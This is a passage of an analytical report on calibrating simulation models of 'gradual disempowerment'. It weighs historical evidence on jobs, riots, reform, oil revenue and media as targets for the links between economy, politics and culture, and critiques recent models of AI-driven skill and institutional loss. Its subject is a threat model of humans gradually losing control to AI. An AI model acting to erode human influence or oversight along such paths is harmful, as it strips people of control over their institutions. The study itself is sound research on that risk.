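The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group at the start. If just over five in every hundred young workers had taken less exposed jobs instead, the gap would have been 19% with nobody out of work. Total employment in the age group actually fell by about 2%. The example of the two towns has the same problem, with areas in place of occupations.

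Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as descriptive, not causal. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points (standard error 3.6). Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9 points (standard error 5.3). It is unclear which figure is better, because graduate jobs may have weakened for reasons other than AI, but AI may also be best at the knowledge that universities teach.

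Up to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services but different results for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed its survey weights.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home explains much of the fall in junior hiring because it makes new staff harder to supervise and train. The jobs that people can do from home are also mostly the ones exposed to AI. Using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, they first estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately. A large difference in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025.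 When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing supports them. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that also points to remote work.

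Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that allowing for remote work reduces their gap only from 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They point out that exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, had only returned to their earlier position by November 2022, and then kept falling for over three years. The fall was steepest where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work does not obviously explain. The share due to remote work could therefore be anything from about a sixth to nearly all, depending on the data source.

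**Graduate unemployment.** According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, 5.6% of new graduates were unemployed in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points more than three years earlier. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) describes a change in these data but no "job apocalypse". The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues against AI as the cause, mainly because unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

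The payroll and unemployment figures are compatible. Unemployment statistics count only jobless people who are looking for work, so a graduate who takes a job in a café or goes back to university does not raise the rate. A simulator of this period should produce both a wide gap between occupations and a modest rise in unemployment.

### The targets in one table

The error bands for Britain, robots and China extend half the central value either way, a rough judgement meant to cover the disputes as well as sampling error. A modeller with a published standard error for the exact quantity could start from that instead, but would still have to add model discrepancy, as in history matching. The band for young workers runs from the bottom of the 95% interval without the education adjustment to the top of the 95% interval with it.

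| Episode | Quantity | Central value | Error band | Simulator output to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | Real wage relative to output per worker | −23% | −35% to −12% | Average wage in consumer prices, divided by output per worker |
| Britain, 1780–1840 | Labour's share of national income | −23% or 0 | Test each value separately | Total wages divided by national income |
| Telephone operators, 1920–1940 | Employment of later young women | No fall | Direction only | Employment of newcomers in automated and other cities |
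| Telephone operators, 1920–1940 | Employment and pay of existing operators after ten years | Lower | Direction only | The same for simulated people whose jobs disappeared |
| Robots, 1990–2007 | Local jobs lost per robot | 5.6 | 2.8 to 8.4 | Gap between areas with more and fewer robots |
| China, 2000–2019 | Local fall in the share of people in work | 1.3 points | 0.7 to 2.0 points | Gap between areas with average exposure and none |
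| Generative AI, 2022–2026 | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most against least exposed fifth of occupations | −18 points | −25 to +1 points | The same gap between simulated occupations |
| Generative AI, 2023–2026 | Rise in new graduates' unemployment | 1.6 points | 0 to 1.6 points for AI's part | Rise in graduate unemployment due to AI |

Only the British rows and the last one describe a whole economy. The band in the last row also assumes that nothing else was pushing graduate unemployment down at the time.

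In the two-coupling example, these targets apply to E, the total economic loss, not to the original shock d, because the measured losses already include any feedback from politics. Using them there would also require deciding how many points of lost influence correspond to one point of lost employment, which none of these researchers measured.

### Recovery and the choice of episodes

In every past case, people could do things that the new machines could not. The telephone company automated switching, but offices still needed typists. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, AI might also take the jobs that displaced workers would move into, in which case a recovery rate estimated from past cases would not apply.

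Suppose automation removes 10 points of employment each decade and new work restores half of the accumulated loss by the end of each decade. The loss is 5 points after one decade and never reaches 10. Now suppose automation removes only 5 points each decade and no new work appears. The loss is again 5 points after one decade, but it reaches 25 after five, compared with 9.7 in the first case. A few years of data on AI cannot distinguish these cases, and a modeller who takes the recovery rate from the past has assumed that the loss will level off.

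The historical rate is still a useful starting point. A modeller can calibrate it on the older episodes, then lower it step by step and report the level at which the model's conclusion changes. Evidence that displaced workers were taking longer to find comparable work than the telephone operators' successors did would then bear directly on that conclusion.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Economists and historians study the handloom weavers and the factory towns because the people involved suffered, and they do little research on technologies that changed jobs without much hardship. If the employment effects of twenty technologies averaged zero and followed a normal distribution, the four most harmful would still lie, on average, about 1.3 standard deviations on the harmful side. The telephone study is a partial exception, since it found that the fears of the time were largely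 misplaced for young women entering work.

The payroll study may have a milder form of the same problem, because its headline result is for the only one of six age groups with a large gap. But the gap widened after the first version appeared in August 2025, and those later data could not have influenced the choice of group.

The two biases do not cancel out, because they affect different parameters. Choosing painful episodes exaggerates the initial loss, while relying on the past may exaggerate the speed of recovery. To reduce the selection bias, a modeller could choose episodes by a fixed rule before looking at what happened to the workers. For example, the rule could select every occupation whose share of the American workforce halved within thirty years of a new machine's arrival, so that the famous cases would be a few among many.

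## How economic change has moved political power: targets for the links between systems

Records of jobs and wages can calibrate the economic losses in a model of gradual disempowerment, but the model also has to calculate how much political loss they cause. In the two-coupling example, this is the coupling a = P/E, the points of political loss per point of economic loss. Nobody has measured it in those units. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compare riots, votes or democratic reforms between places where the economy changed a lot and places where it changed little.

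### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain to loosen it from the husks. Threshing machines, which spread faster after 1810, took much of that work away. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers and village craftsmen set fires, broke machines and attacked the authorities in more than 3,000 incidents, known as the Swing riots.

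In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of the others. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Dividing the gap in riot risk by the gap in unemployment gives a rough analogue of P/E, with the risk of a riot rising by about six percentage points for each extra point of winter unemployment.

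Unrest could also have affected the number of machines, because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying them. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers preferred to grow it on light soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines whether or not their labourers were likely to riot. Before 1830, soil type made no clear difference to unrest.

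In the direct comparison, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots, whereas the soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6. The higher figure cannot be the effect of a single machine, because the roughly 600 machines in the records would then imply some 3,800 riots, and the data contain only about 3,000.

Machines missing from the records probably explain the excess. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but Caprettini and Voth found advertisements for machines in only 36 of them. If the records include about one machine in nine, the soil method implies roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine. That figure assumes that soil affected unrest only through machines, but the poor harvest before the riots may have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others.

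The effect of a machine was about a third as large in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, as in parishes farther away. It was larger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. A modeller should therefore let *a* depend on the other means of support available to displaced workers.

Machines had been spreading for twenty years before the riots, and in 1830 there was also bad weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. One wave of riots cannot show how often similar job losses happen without riots.

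### From riots to electoral reform

The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave parliamentary seats to industrial cities and roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of riots helped bring about the Act. The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs and Radicals supported and most Tories opposed.

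Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Allowing for earlier results, each extra riot raised the reformers' share of the seats by 0.47 percentage points (standard error 0.18). Riots between 50 and 75 km away made no clear difference, and the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election. As a further check, they used the walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began, to predict the number of riots in each constituency. The estimates from this method and from a comparison of matched constituencies were two to five times as large.

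The reformers' average share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck attribute 5.2 points of the rise to the riots and describe this as about half, but it is 38%.

Later work on the same reform weakens the case that rural riots helped bring it about. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) studies the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. It finds that violent unrest in towns had some influence on members of parliament, but unrest in the countryside did not. Peaceful campaigning, mass support and political self-interest also mattered. The earlier result can also be true, since voters who lived near the riots may have reacted more strongly than politicians in London.

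The effect may have the same direction elsewhere. Aidt, Leon and colleagues write in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

This fits poorly with the two-coupling example, which assumes that economic loss causes political loss. In 1831, the labourers' economic loss helped other people gain the vote, but the labourers gained nothing from the Act, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death. The sign of a therefore depends on whose influence the index measures, and a prior between 0 and 1 rules out the possibility that unrest wins people more power.

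The same response might not follow job losses caused by AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on anyone. An estimate from 1831 applies to a state that had to send human soldiers against unrest.

An earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also gives some evidence about b, the link from politics back to the economy. Its abstract reports that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. This would make b negative, because resistance slowed the change that was displacing workers. The published article does not repeat the claim, so a modeller should treat it as a reason to allow negative values of b rather than as a target.

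Political change can also lead to further political change, which the two equations leave out. According to PoliSciData's summary of a study by Aidt and Leon-Ablan, areas that gained representation in 1832 sent more petitions to parliament afterwards.

### Imports and votes

Modern voting records are better than riot counts, but they raise the same problem of direction. In a 2020 study, David Autor and colleagues compared American areas by their exposure to Chinese imports. The more exposed counties moved towards Republican presidential candidates. In elections to Congress, exposed majority-white districts became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority districts became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

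Voters who punish a government are using the influence they have, so a change in which party wins is not a loss of influence. Modellers can use these results to calibrate how voters react to economic loss, but not to set P.

### Oil revenue and the state's need for its citizens

Governments funded by oil are the usual precedent for a state that no longer needs its people. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil money strengthens authoritarian rulers because it lets them lower taxes and reward supporters. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested the idea by tracking changes within each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil harmed democracy.

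Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change in about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as the oil producers.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received oil profits. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their countries' oil industries in the 1970s. According to one study they cite, the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They say they cannot prove this explanation without better data on nationalisation.

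A modeller who had calibrated this link on data from before 1975 would have found no effect and been wrong about the next three decades. In a model of AI, whether companies or governments collect the profits may matter as much as how large the profits are.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale over five years by 1 point if the effect is assumed to have changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if in 1984. The share of government revenue that comes from natural resources would be a closer parallel to a state that depends on taxes on AI profits, but Haber and Menaldo had that figure for only 18 countries.

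Democracy may also increase oil production, because rich democracies invest more in extraction. Andersen and Ross suggest this as a possible reason why oil and democracy were positively associated in some of the older data.

Andersen and Ross also cite research showing that oil keeps authoritarian countries from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. This seriously limits how well the oil evidence applies to gradual disempowerment, which concerns people losing political influence they already have. Similarly, Masi and colleagues (2024) found that income from concentrated resources weakened states' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions limited executive power. The oil evidence therefore supports a strong link for countries with weak institutions, and perhaps none for established democracies.

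### Soldiers and television

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage measured a related link using inheritance tax rates in 19 countries over two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies later taxed large inheritances much more heavily, while extending the vote made little difference. Most of the mass armies belong to the two world wars, so the evidence is closer to two events than to 19 independent cases. It also concerns what citizens received, not how much power they had. It can serve as a weak pattern for a model to reproduce, in which states that need more of their people as soldiers tax the rich more.

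For the link from culture to politics, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied the arrival of Fox News, a conservative American television channel. By 2000, cable companies had added it in about a fifth of the towns in their data. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar ones. The cable companies could have favoured towns that were already moving to the right, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found little sign of this after allowing for the towns' characteristics.

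They estimate that the channel persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers, depending on how one counts the audience. The direction of the effect depends on the channel's politics, so only its size could apply to another country.

### Targets for a simulator

The range for seats in the table runs from the direct estimate to five times that figure.

| Link | Quantity | Value or range | Simulator output to compare |
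|---|---|---|---|
| Economy to politics | Risk of unrest where machines replace workers | About double | Share of areas with unrest, with and without displacement |
| Economy to politics | Effect of machines on unrest where other work is near | About a third of the effect elsewhere | The same effect in areas with many and few other jobs |
| Unrest to reform | Extra seats for reformers per nearby riot | 0.5 to 2.4 points | Support for reform in areas near and far from unrest |
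| State's income to democracy | Fall in democracy score over five years per $2,618 of oil income per person | 1 to 4.7 points of 100, after about 1980 | Political influence in states with and without such income |
| Culture to politics | Change in vote share when a partisan channel arrives | 0.4 to 0.7 points | Votes in areas with and without the channel |

None of these quantities is a loss of human influence, so a modeller should make the simulator produce riots, seats or votes and compare those with the historical figures. Converting the figures directly into values of *a* would require knowing how much influence a riot represents, and nobody knows that.

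### What a rough estimate of P/E does in the example

Suppose a modeller had such an exchange rate and estimated P/E at 0.5, to within a factor of two. Then a lies between 0.25 and 1. If E is known to be 12.5, ab must be 0.2, so overestimating a by some factor means underestimating b by the same factor, and vice versa.

| a | b | Political loss after a 10-point shock to the economy | Economic loss after a 10-point shock to politics |
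|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

If E is known only to within 10%, b can be anywhere from 0.11 to 1. Both pieces of evidence together leave 22% of the square, compared with 27% for E alone, so the historical estimate adds little.

The result is worse if b also comes from a historical study with the same error and no measurement of E constrains a and b jointly. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the economic loss is 12.5 points. Halving both values gives a loss of 10.5 points, and doubling both gives 50.

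A factor of two is also optimistic. Multiplying the lowest estimate of riots per recorded machine by the lowest estimate of seats per riot gives 0.17 percentage points of seats per machine, and multiplying the highest estimates gives 15, about 90 times as much. The multiplication is crude, because one study counts riots within a parish and the other counts them within 10 km of a constituency, but an error of that size would rule out almost none of the range of a.

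### Links without a usable estimate

Researchers have measured culture's influence on the economy only indirectly. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc used the attitudes of emigrants' descendants in the United States to infer how trusting people in various countries used to be, and found that this inherited trust raised economic growth. Their result does not give a coupling strength, because it measures growth rather than human control of the economy. Similarly, studies of how companies and governments influence culture through advertising and schooling usually measure sales or attitudes rather than who steers the culture.

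Two parts of the hypothesis have no precedent to measure, because every army and every culture so far has depended on people.

Kulveit and colleagues propose filling the gaps with new measurements, including the shares of GDP, major corporate decisions and popular content that come from AI, and the complexity of legislation. They also suggest tracking AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power.

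National totals of this kind would tend to rise together, so it would be hard to tell which system was affecting which. The studies of riots and television could separate cause from effect because the change reached some places before others. Statistical agencies could collect the new measures by region and start before AI is widespread in all of them, so that later researchers can compare regions.

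## Existing models of AI-driven loss of human capability and influence, and how they were calibrated

Regional records of AI's influence do not exist yet, but at least four papers from 2025 and 2026 contain equations for how AI could erode people's skills, wages or role in government. Only one fits its equations to a series of observations, and none uses history matching or approximate Bayesian computation.

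### Skills that fade when AI does the work

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to a skill when people hand the work to AI. H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do, and they forget at a rate β in proportion to what they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn a skill from almost nothing. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. Delegation grows when K exceeds H and also because other people delegate, and δ sets the strength of this second effect.

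The equations have two stable end states when K is below 1. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no capability left. Which state a society reaches depends on where it starts.

Park and colleagues estimated β separately in four domains, with the formula β = −ln(1 − decline) / time. For example, doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel had a 21% lower detection rate when they worked without it, which gives −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 per week. The last column below is calculated from these rates.

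| Domain | Decline used | Fitted β | Time to lose half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams after practice with GPT-4 | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Detecting bowel growths | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 35 weeks |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% after 36 months | 0.01 per month | 6 years |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% after 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

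One parameter can always match one number exactly, so these fits do not test the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fits have no degrees of freedom. They describe the rates as spanning a factor of about 25, but that figure compares a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same units, the doctors' rate is about 43 times the pilots'.

Two of the declines also don't measure lost skill. The 30% for navigation comes from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, which shows how closely the two are related, not how much memory people lost. The 38% for aviation is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, which the team treated as a 38% fall in average capability.

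### The fit to school test scores

The stronger evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score across OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues first fitted the capability equation to the seven data points in this series, using the spread of smartphones and mobile internet in place of D. The fit was close, but learning rates (α) from 0.0001 to 0.1 matched about equally well, so the data did not identify α.

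The calibration then used 102 data points from 15 countries, with each country's internet adoption as D. This gave α = 0.013 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.038), β = 0.004 and a scaling factor of 787 that converts capability into PISA points. The fit explained 94.6% of the variation. It also had the best BIC, at 521, against 547 for an exponential decline with 16 parameters and 541 for straight lines with 30. BIC rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better.

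That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. With only three shared numbers, the model predicts that countries with little internet access score highest, yet Indonesia scores far below Sweden. Each country's curve must therefore start from its own score, which adds up to 15 more numbers taken from the data. If all 15 count as parameters, the penalty rises by 15 × ln 102, or about 69, and the model's score becomes 590. Fitting the starting scores freely would improve the match, but the model would have to explain about 96.5% of the variation to equal the exponential's score.

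Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation. A student with a phone may use it to cheat on homework, to watch lessons or for neither. Anything else that spread through the same countries in the same years would also fit the data about as well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis cannot establish a cause.

They also compared their model with a straight line, an exponential and a logistic curve on the seven OECD averages. Their model did best, but it beat the logistic curve by only 1.7 points of AIC (a score similar to BIC), too little to choose between them. It also had the technology series as an extra input. Most importantly, the models differ in whether capability collapses suddenly, and a 5.6% decline over two decades includes no collapse that could distinguish them.

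### The threshold near 0.85

The claimed threshold is the value of K at which average capability falls most steeply in an agent-based version of the model with 100 simulated people and 200 time steps. The team ran this version 50 times at each of 50 values of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95.

These runs use α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, not the values from the school data, and a time step has no stated length. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and about 10% of their tasks delegated, and the threshold depends on both choices. In a version in the supplement that starts at 0.95 and 2%, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. A lower starting capability would reduce the threshold, and in the school fit the average student of 2003 has a capability of only 0.64.

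Varying other parameters gave thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.93. The paper also reports that the threshold falls as AI can do a larger share of tasks, which the model sets at 70%. But that share appears in neither equation, so a reader would have to study the code to see how the model uses it.

Park and colleagues placed real systems on the K scale by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by human experts' scores and averaging the results. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. By this measure AI crossed the threshold in March 2023, so the predicted collapse should have begun.

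The time steps have no unit, so it is unclear when this should become visible. At full delegation, a skill would halve in eight months at the endoscopy rate and in about 170 years at the rate from the school panel.

The latest test results allow a rough check of the school model. According to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*, the OECD's mathematics average fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463. If time in the model runs in years, scores can fall by at most 0.004 × 472, or 1.9 points a year, even if students delegate everything and learn nothing. That is less than 6 points in three years, so the fitted rates are too slow to match the actual decline, although that decline was only about 2% of the score, far short of a collapse.

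The details do not fit the model well either. Science scores stayed broadly stable over the same three years, although students can use AI for science homework too. In NDTV's *501 In 2006 To 469 In 2025*, mathematics scores for 23 countries were fairly level in the late 2000s and early 2010s, while internet use was spreading, and fell most sharply after the pandemic.

Evidence on chatbots is mixed. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that 46% of OECD students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who did not use them for schoolwork generally did better in science, as Qazinform notes, but among those who used AI to learn, moderate users did slightly better than rare or intensive ones. None of these comparisons shows that chatbot use caused the difference. The studies of exam students and doctors did find worse unaided performance after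 people relied on AI, but the team used these studies to set β, so they cannot also test the model.

### Whether the loss is irreversible

Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as nearly irreversible, and their supplement puts recovery from zero to half capability at about 2,000 time steps with all AI removed. That figure is 1/(αε), which ignores that learning speeds up as capability returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps, and elsewhere the paper gives 78 for the same ε. Losing 99% of a skill under full delegation takes about 154 steps, and regaining 99% from zero without AI takes about 182. Recovery is therefore slower than loss, but not by the "orders of magnitude" Park and colleagues describe.

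The delegation equation keeps the simulated society dependent, because once K is far above H, people hand the work back to AI as soon as they can. The practical question is whether a society could hold back delegation long enough to relearn, and the data on forgetting don't help answer it.

In the policy simulations at K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raises it from 0.13 to 0.35. Practice plausibly preserves skill, but the sizes of these gains, like the earlier results, depend on the assumed rates. Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

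### Models with no fit to data

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models institutions after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. C is the capacity of human institutions to challenge AI recommendations, and D is the share of decisions they delegate. Each year,

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α), where the α applies only if the capacity goes unused.

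The bracket can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall but never rise. The equation therefore guarantees irreversible loss in every scenario, a result Sahoo reports as a sign of robustness. A model in which institutions could rebuild capacity would need a recovery term, and the dispute is over whether that term is large enough.

Sahoo took δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09 from published research on outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting. Some of that research measured monthly losses of 10% to 20%, which would compound to 72% to 93% over a year, so the sources do not consistently support a yearly rate near 9%. Sahoo states no values for the other parts of the model, including the level at which loss becomes irreversible.

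The timeline follows mostly from the assumed rates. With a total yearly loss of 5%, 17% or 30%, capacity reaches the irreversible level after 40–50, 15–20 or 8–12 years, respectively. Multiplying each rate by the midpoint of its range of years gives 2.3, 3.0 and 3.0, so dividing 3 by the assumed rate gives roughly the same times.

For historical support, Sahoo classified US federal spending as prevention or emergency response. Prevention spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 in constant prices and did not recover after the financial crisis. These data measure spending rather than the ability to make decisions and cover only one country, and AI played no part in the decline.

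Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, link human cognition H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI models M. People who rely on AI think less, produce poorer text and so supply poorer training data for the next models. With u as the degree of reliance, the equations are

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

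where A is the amount of AI-generated content, proportional to uM, S is synthetic noise, proportional to A, and the r terms stand for outside help such as education. Wu and colleagues claim that beyond a critical reliance the system tips into a degraded state. But for any fixed u above zero the equations are linear and have a single stable resting point, which moves smoothly as u changes. With a = b = 1 and no outside help, H settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 3 at u = 0.25, 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.33 at u = 0.75.

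The loop is also incomplete, because neither Q nor M appears in the equation for H. It would close if reliance grew with AI capability, and that version might have a threshold. The simulations use chosen values and no observations, and Wu and colleagues say that the model is not a validated description of society. Their predictions could still become calibration targets, such as the prediction that people's writing grows less varied as they use AI more.

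*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) models output as the product of capital, AI capital, human labour and AI labour, each raised to a fixed power. Each worker earns what the last hour of work adds to output. The paper concludes that wages fall to zero as firms replace people, but in this type of equation, if human labour shrinks while everything else stays the same, the wage of the remaining workers rises without limit. The human share of all labour income stays constant, at one half if human and AI labour have equal powers.

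The decline comes from a further assumption that the human wage falls exponentially, at a rate λ, as the AI share of labour rises. When AI does half the work and both wage scales are set to 1, people receive 61% of labour income if λ is 1 and 8% if it is 5, and there are no data for choosing between these values.

| Model | From data | From judgement | For convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Four forgetting rates; three numbers from school tests | Share of tasks AI can do; social pressure to delegate | Learning and forgetting rates behind the threshold; starting values |
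| Sahoo | None fitted | Two yearly loss rates, chosen from published ranges | Response of delegation to lost capacity; point of no return |
| Wu and colleagues | None | None | All |
| Stiefenhofer | None | None | Decay rate of wages; all other values |

### A procedure for a three-system model

None of these models both covers the economy, politics and culture and quantifies the links between them. The methods in earlier sections could be combined to calibrate such a model as follows.

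1. Write down more than one structure. One candidate is the set of six links from Kulveit and colleagues. In *Memetic Capture* (2026) the spiral instead starts with culture, which distorts politics, which distorts economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further.
2. Make the simulator produce things that records contain, such as jobs, riots and votes, as well as losses of influence.
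3. Ask experts for the range and sign of each link, then show them what those ranges imply for the simulated outcomes.
4. Before any calibration run, divide the historical episodes into some for filtering and some for testing, and publish the division. Whole episodes should stay together, because two numbers from the same episode may share the same errors.
5. Set the discrepancy for each output.
6. Use emulators to discard parameter settings in waves, separately for each structure.
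7. Compare the surviving settings with the held-back episodes, and check how many of the discarded settings would have passed too.
8. Run the future from all the surviving settings and report the range for each structure at several discrepancy values. A single average would need a probability for each structure, and summaries of past data can give badly wrong ones.

The first step matters because structure can change the result as much as the parameters do. For example, if every link has a strength of 0.4, a 10-point shock to the economy leads to a final loss of 10.7 points in the culture-first loop, where each system affects only the next. With all six links, the final loss is 21.4 points.

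The two-coupling example shows what the other steps can achieve. Suppose experts allow a to range from 0 to 1 and b from −0.5 to 1, with negative values of b letting politics counteract economic loss. The first episode gives two patterns, an economic loss of 12.5 points (with the same uncertainties as before) and a political loss between a quarter and three quarters as large. Of the allowed settings of a and b, 45% match both patterns.

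In the held-back episode, the shock hits politics first and the economy loses less than half as much as politics. The same pattern occurs under 74% of the surviving settings and 67% of all the settings the experts allowed, so passing this test would have given a model almost no support. Modellers should work out how demanding each test is before choosing which episodes to hold back.

After the test, the second episode can be added to the filter, which limits b to 0.5. With a future shock of 40 points, four times the size of the historical one, the economy then loses between 29 and 64 points.

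### When the future may differ in kind

That range assumes that the links stay as they were. In the example, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and adding three times that to the forecast widens the range only to between 25 and 69. But the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that the links change once employers and governments no longer need people, and a change in the links affects the forecast far more than the discrepancy does.

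| What changes | Economic loss after a shock of 40 points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 to 64 |
| The link from economy to politics strengthens by up to 0.3 | 26 to 84 |
| Both links strengthen by up to 0.3 | 26 to 100, the top of the index |

The lower end also falls slightly, because a stronger link from economy to politics strengthens any political counteraction. The figure of 0.3 is invented, and in a real study experts would have to supply it. No historical episode could correct their estimate, since people were still necessary in all of them. Modellers should therefore report it separately from the error they estimated on past data, so that readers can see how much of the forecast rests on history and how much on a judgement about how far AI changes how the system works.

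Some of the missing processes have a known direction. Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, countries to diverge, and the strongest reactions to come before advanced AI arrives, because people respond to what they expect. Protest would tend to reduce the loss and an arms race between governments might increase it, so a discrepancy centred on zero would describe either poorly. It is better to put any process modellers can name in the simulator, with a wide range for its strength, and use the discrepancy to represent processes nobody has thought of.

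A modeller could estimate a minimum for that remainder by calibrating on episodes before some major change and forecasting the ones after it. The effect of oil on democracy, for example, was absent until about 1980 and clear afterwards. A forecast about AI should allow for at least the typical error in these exercises, since the arrival of AI that can replace people would be a larger break than the nationalisation of oil companies.

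### An index of disempowerment and models trained on old texts

In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described two proposals that could supply better inputs. He called the research an early version.

A Gradual Disempowerment Index would track how much control people are losing over time. It would give a model of this kind the scale that the two-coupling example assumed, and each new year of the index would test earlier forecasts. But its makers would have to decide what counts as lost influence. If they counted a fall in wages as a loss of political influence, that definition would create a link from the economy to politics in the data.

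The other is to train language models only on texts written up to a certain date, such as 1950, ask them to forecast what came next, and score the answers. This could ease the problem that historians giving expert judgement already know how past episodes ended. A model trained on texts up to 1920 could estimate how mechanical switching would affect young women's employment without the result in its training data. Its scores on many such episodes would show whether its estimates of coupling strengths deserve any weight.

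The texts would need careful dating, because one modern footnote in a reprinted book could reveal the answer. There are also far fewer texts from before 1920 than from today, so a poor score might reflect a weak model rather than an unpredictable episode. A good score would show skill at forecasting societies that needed their workers and soldiers, but that skill might not carry over to a society that doesn't need them.
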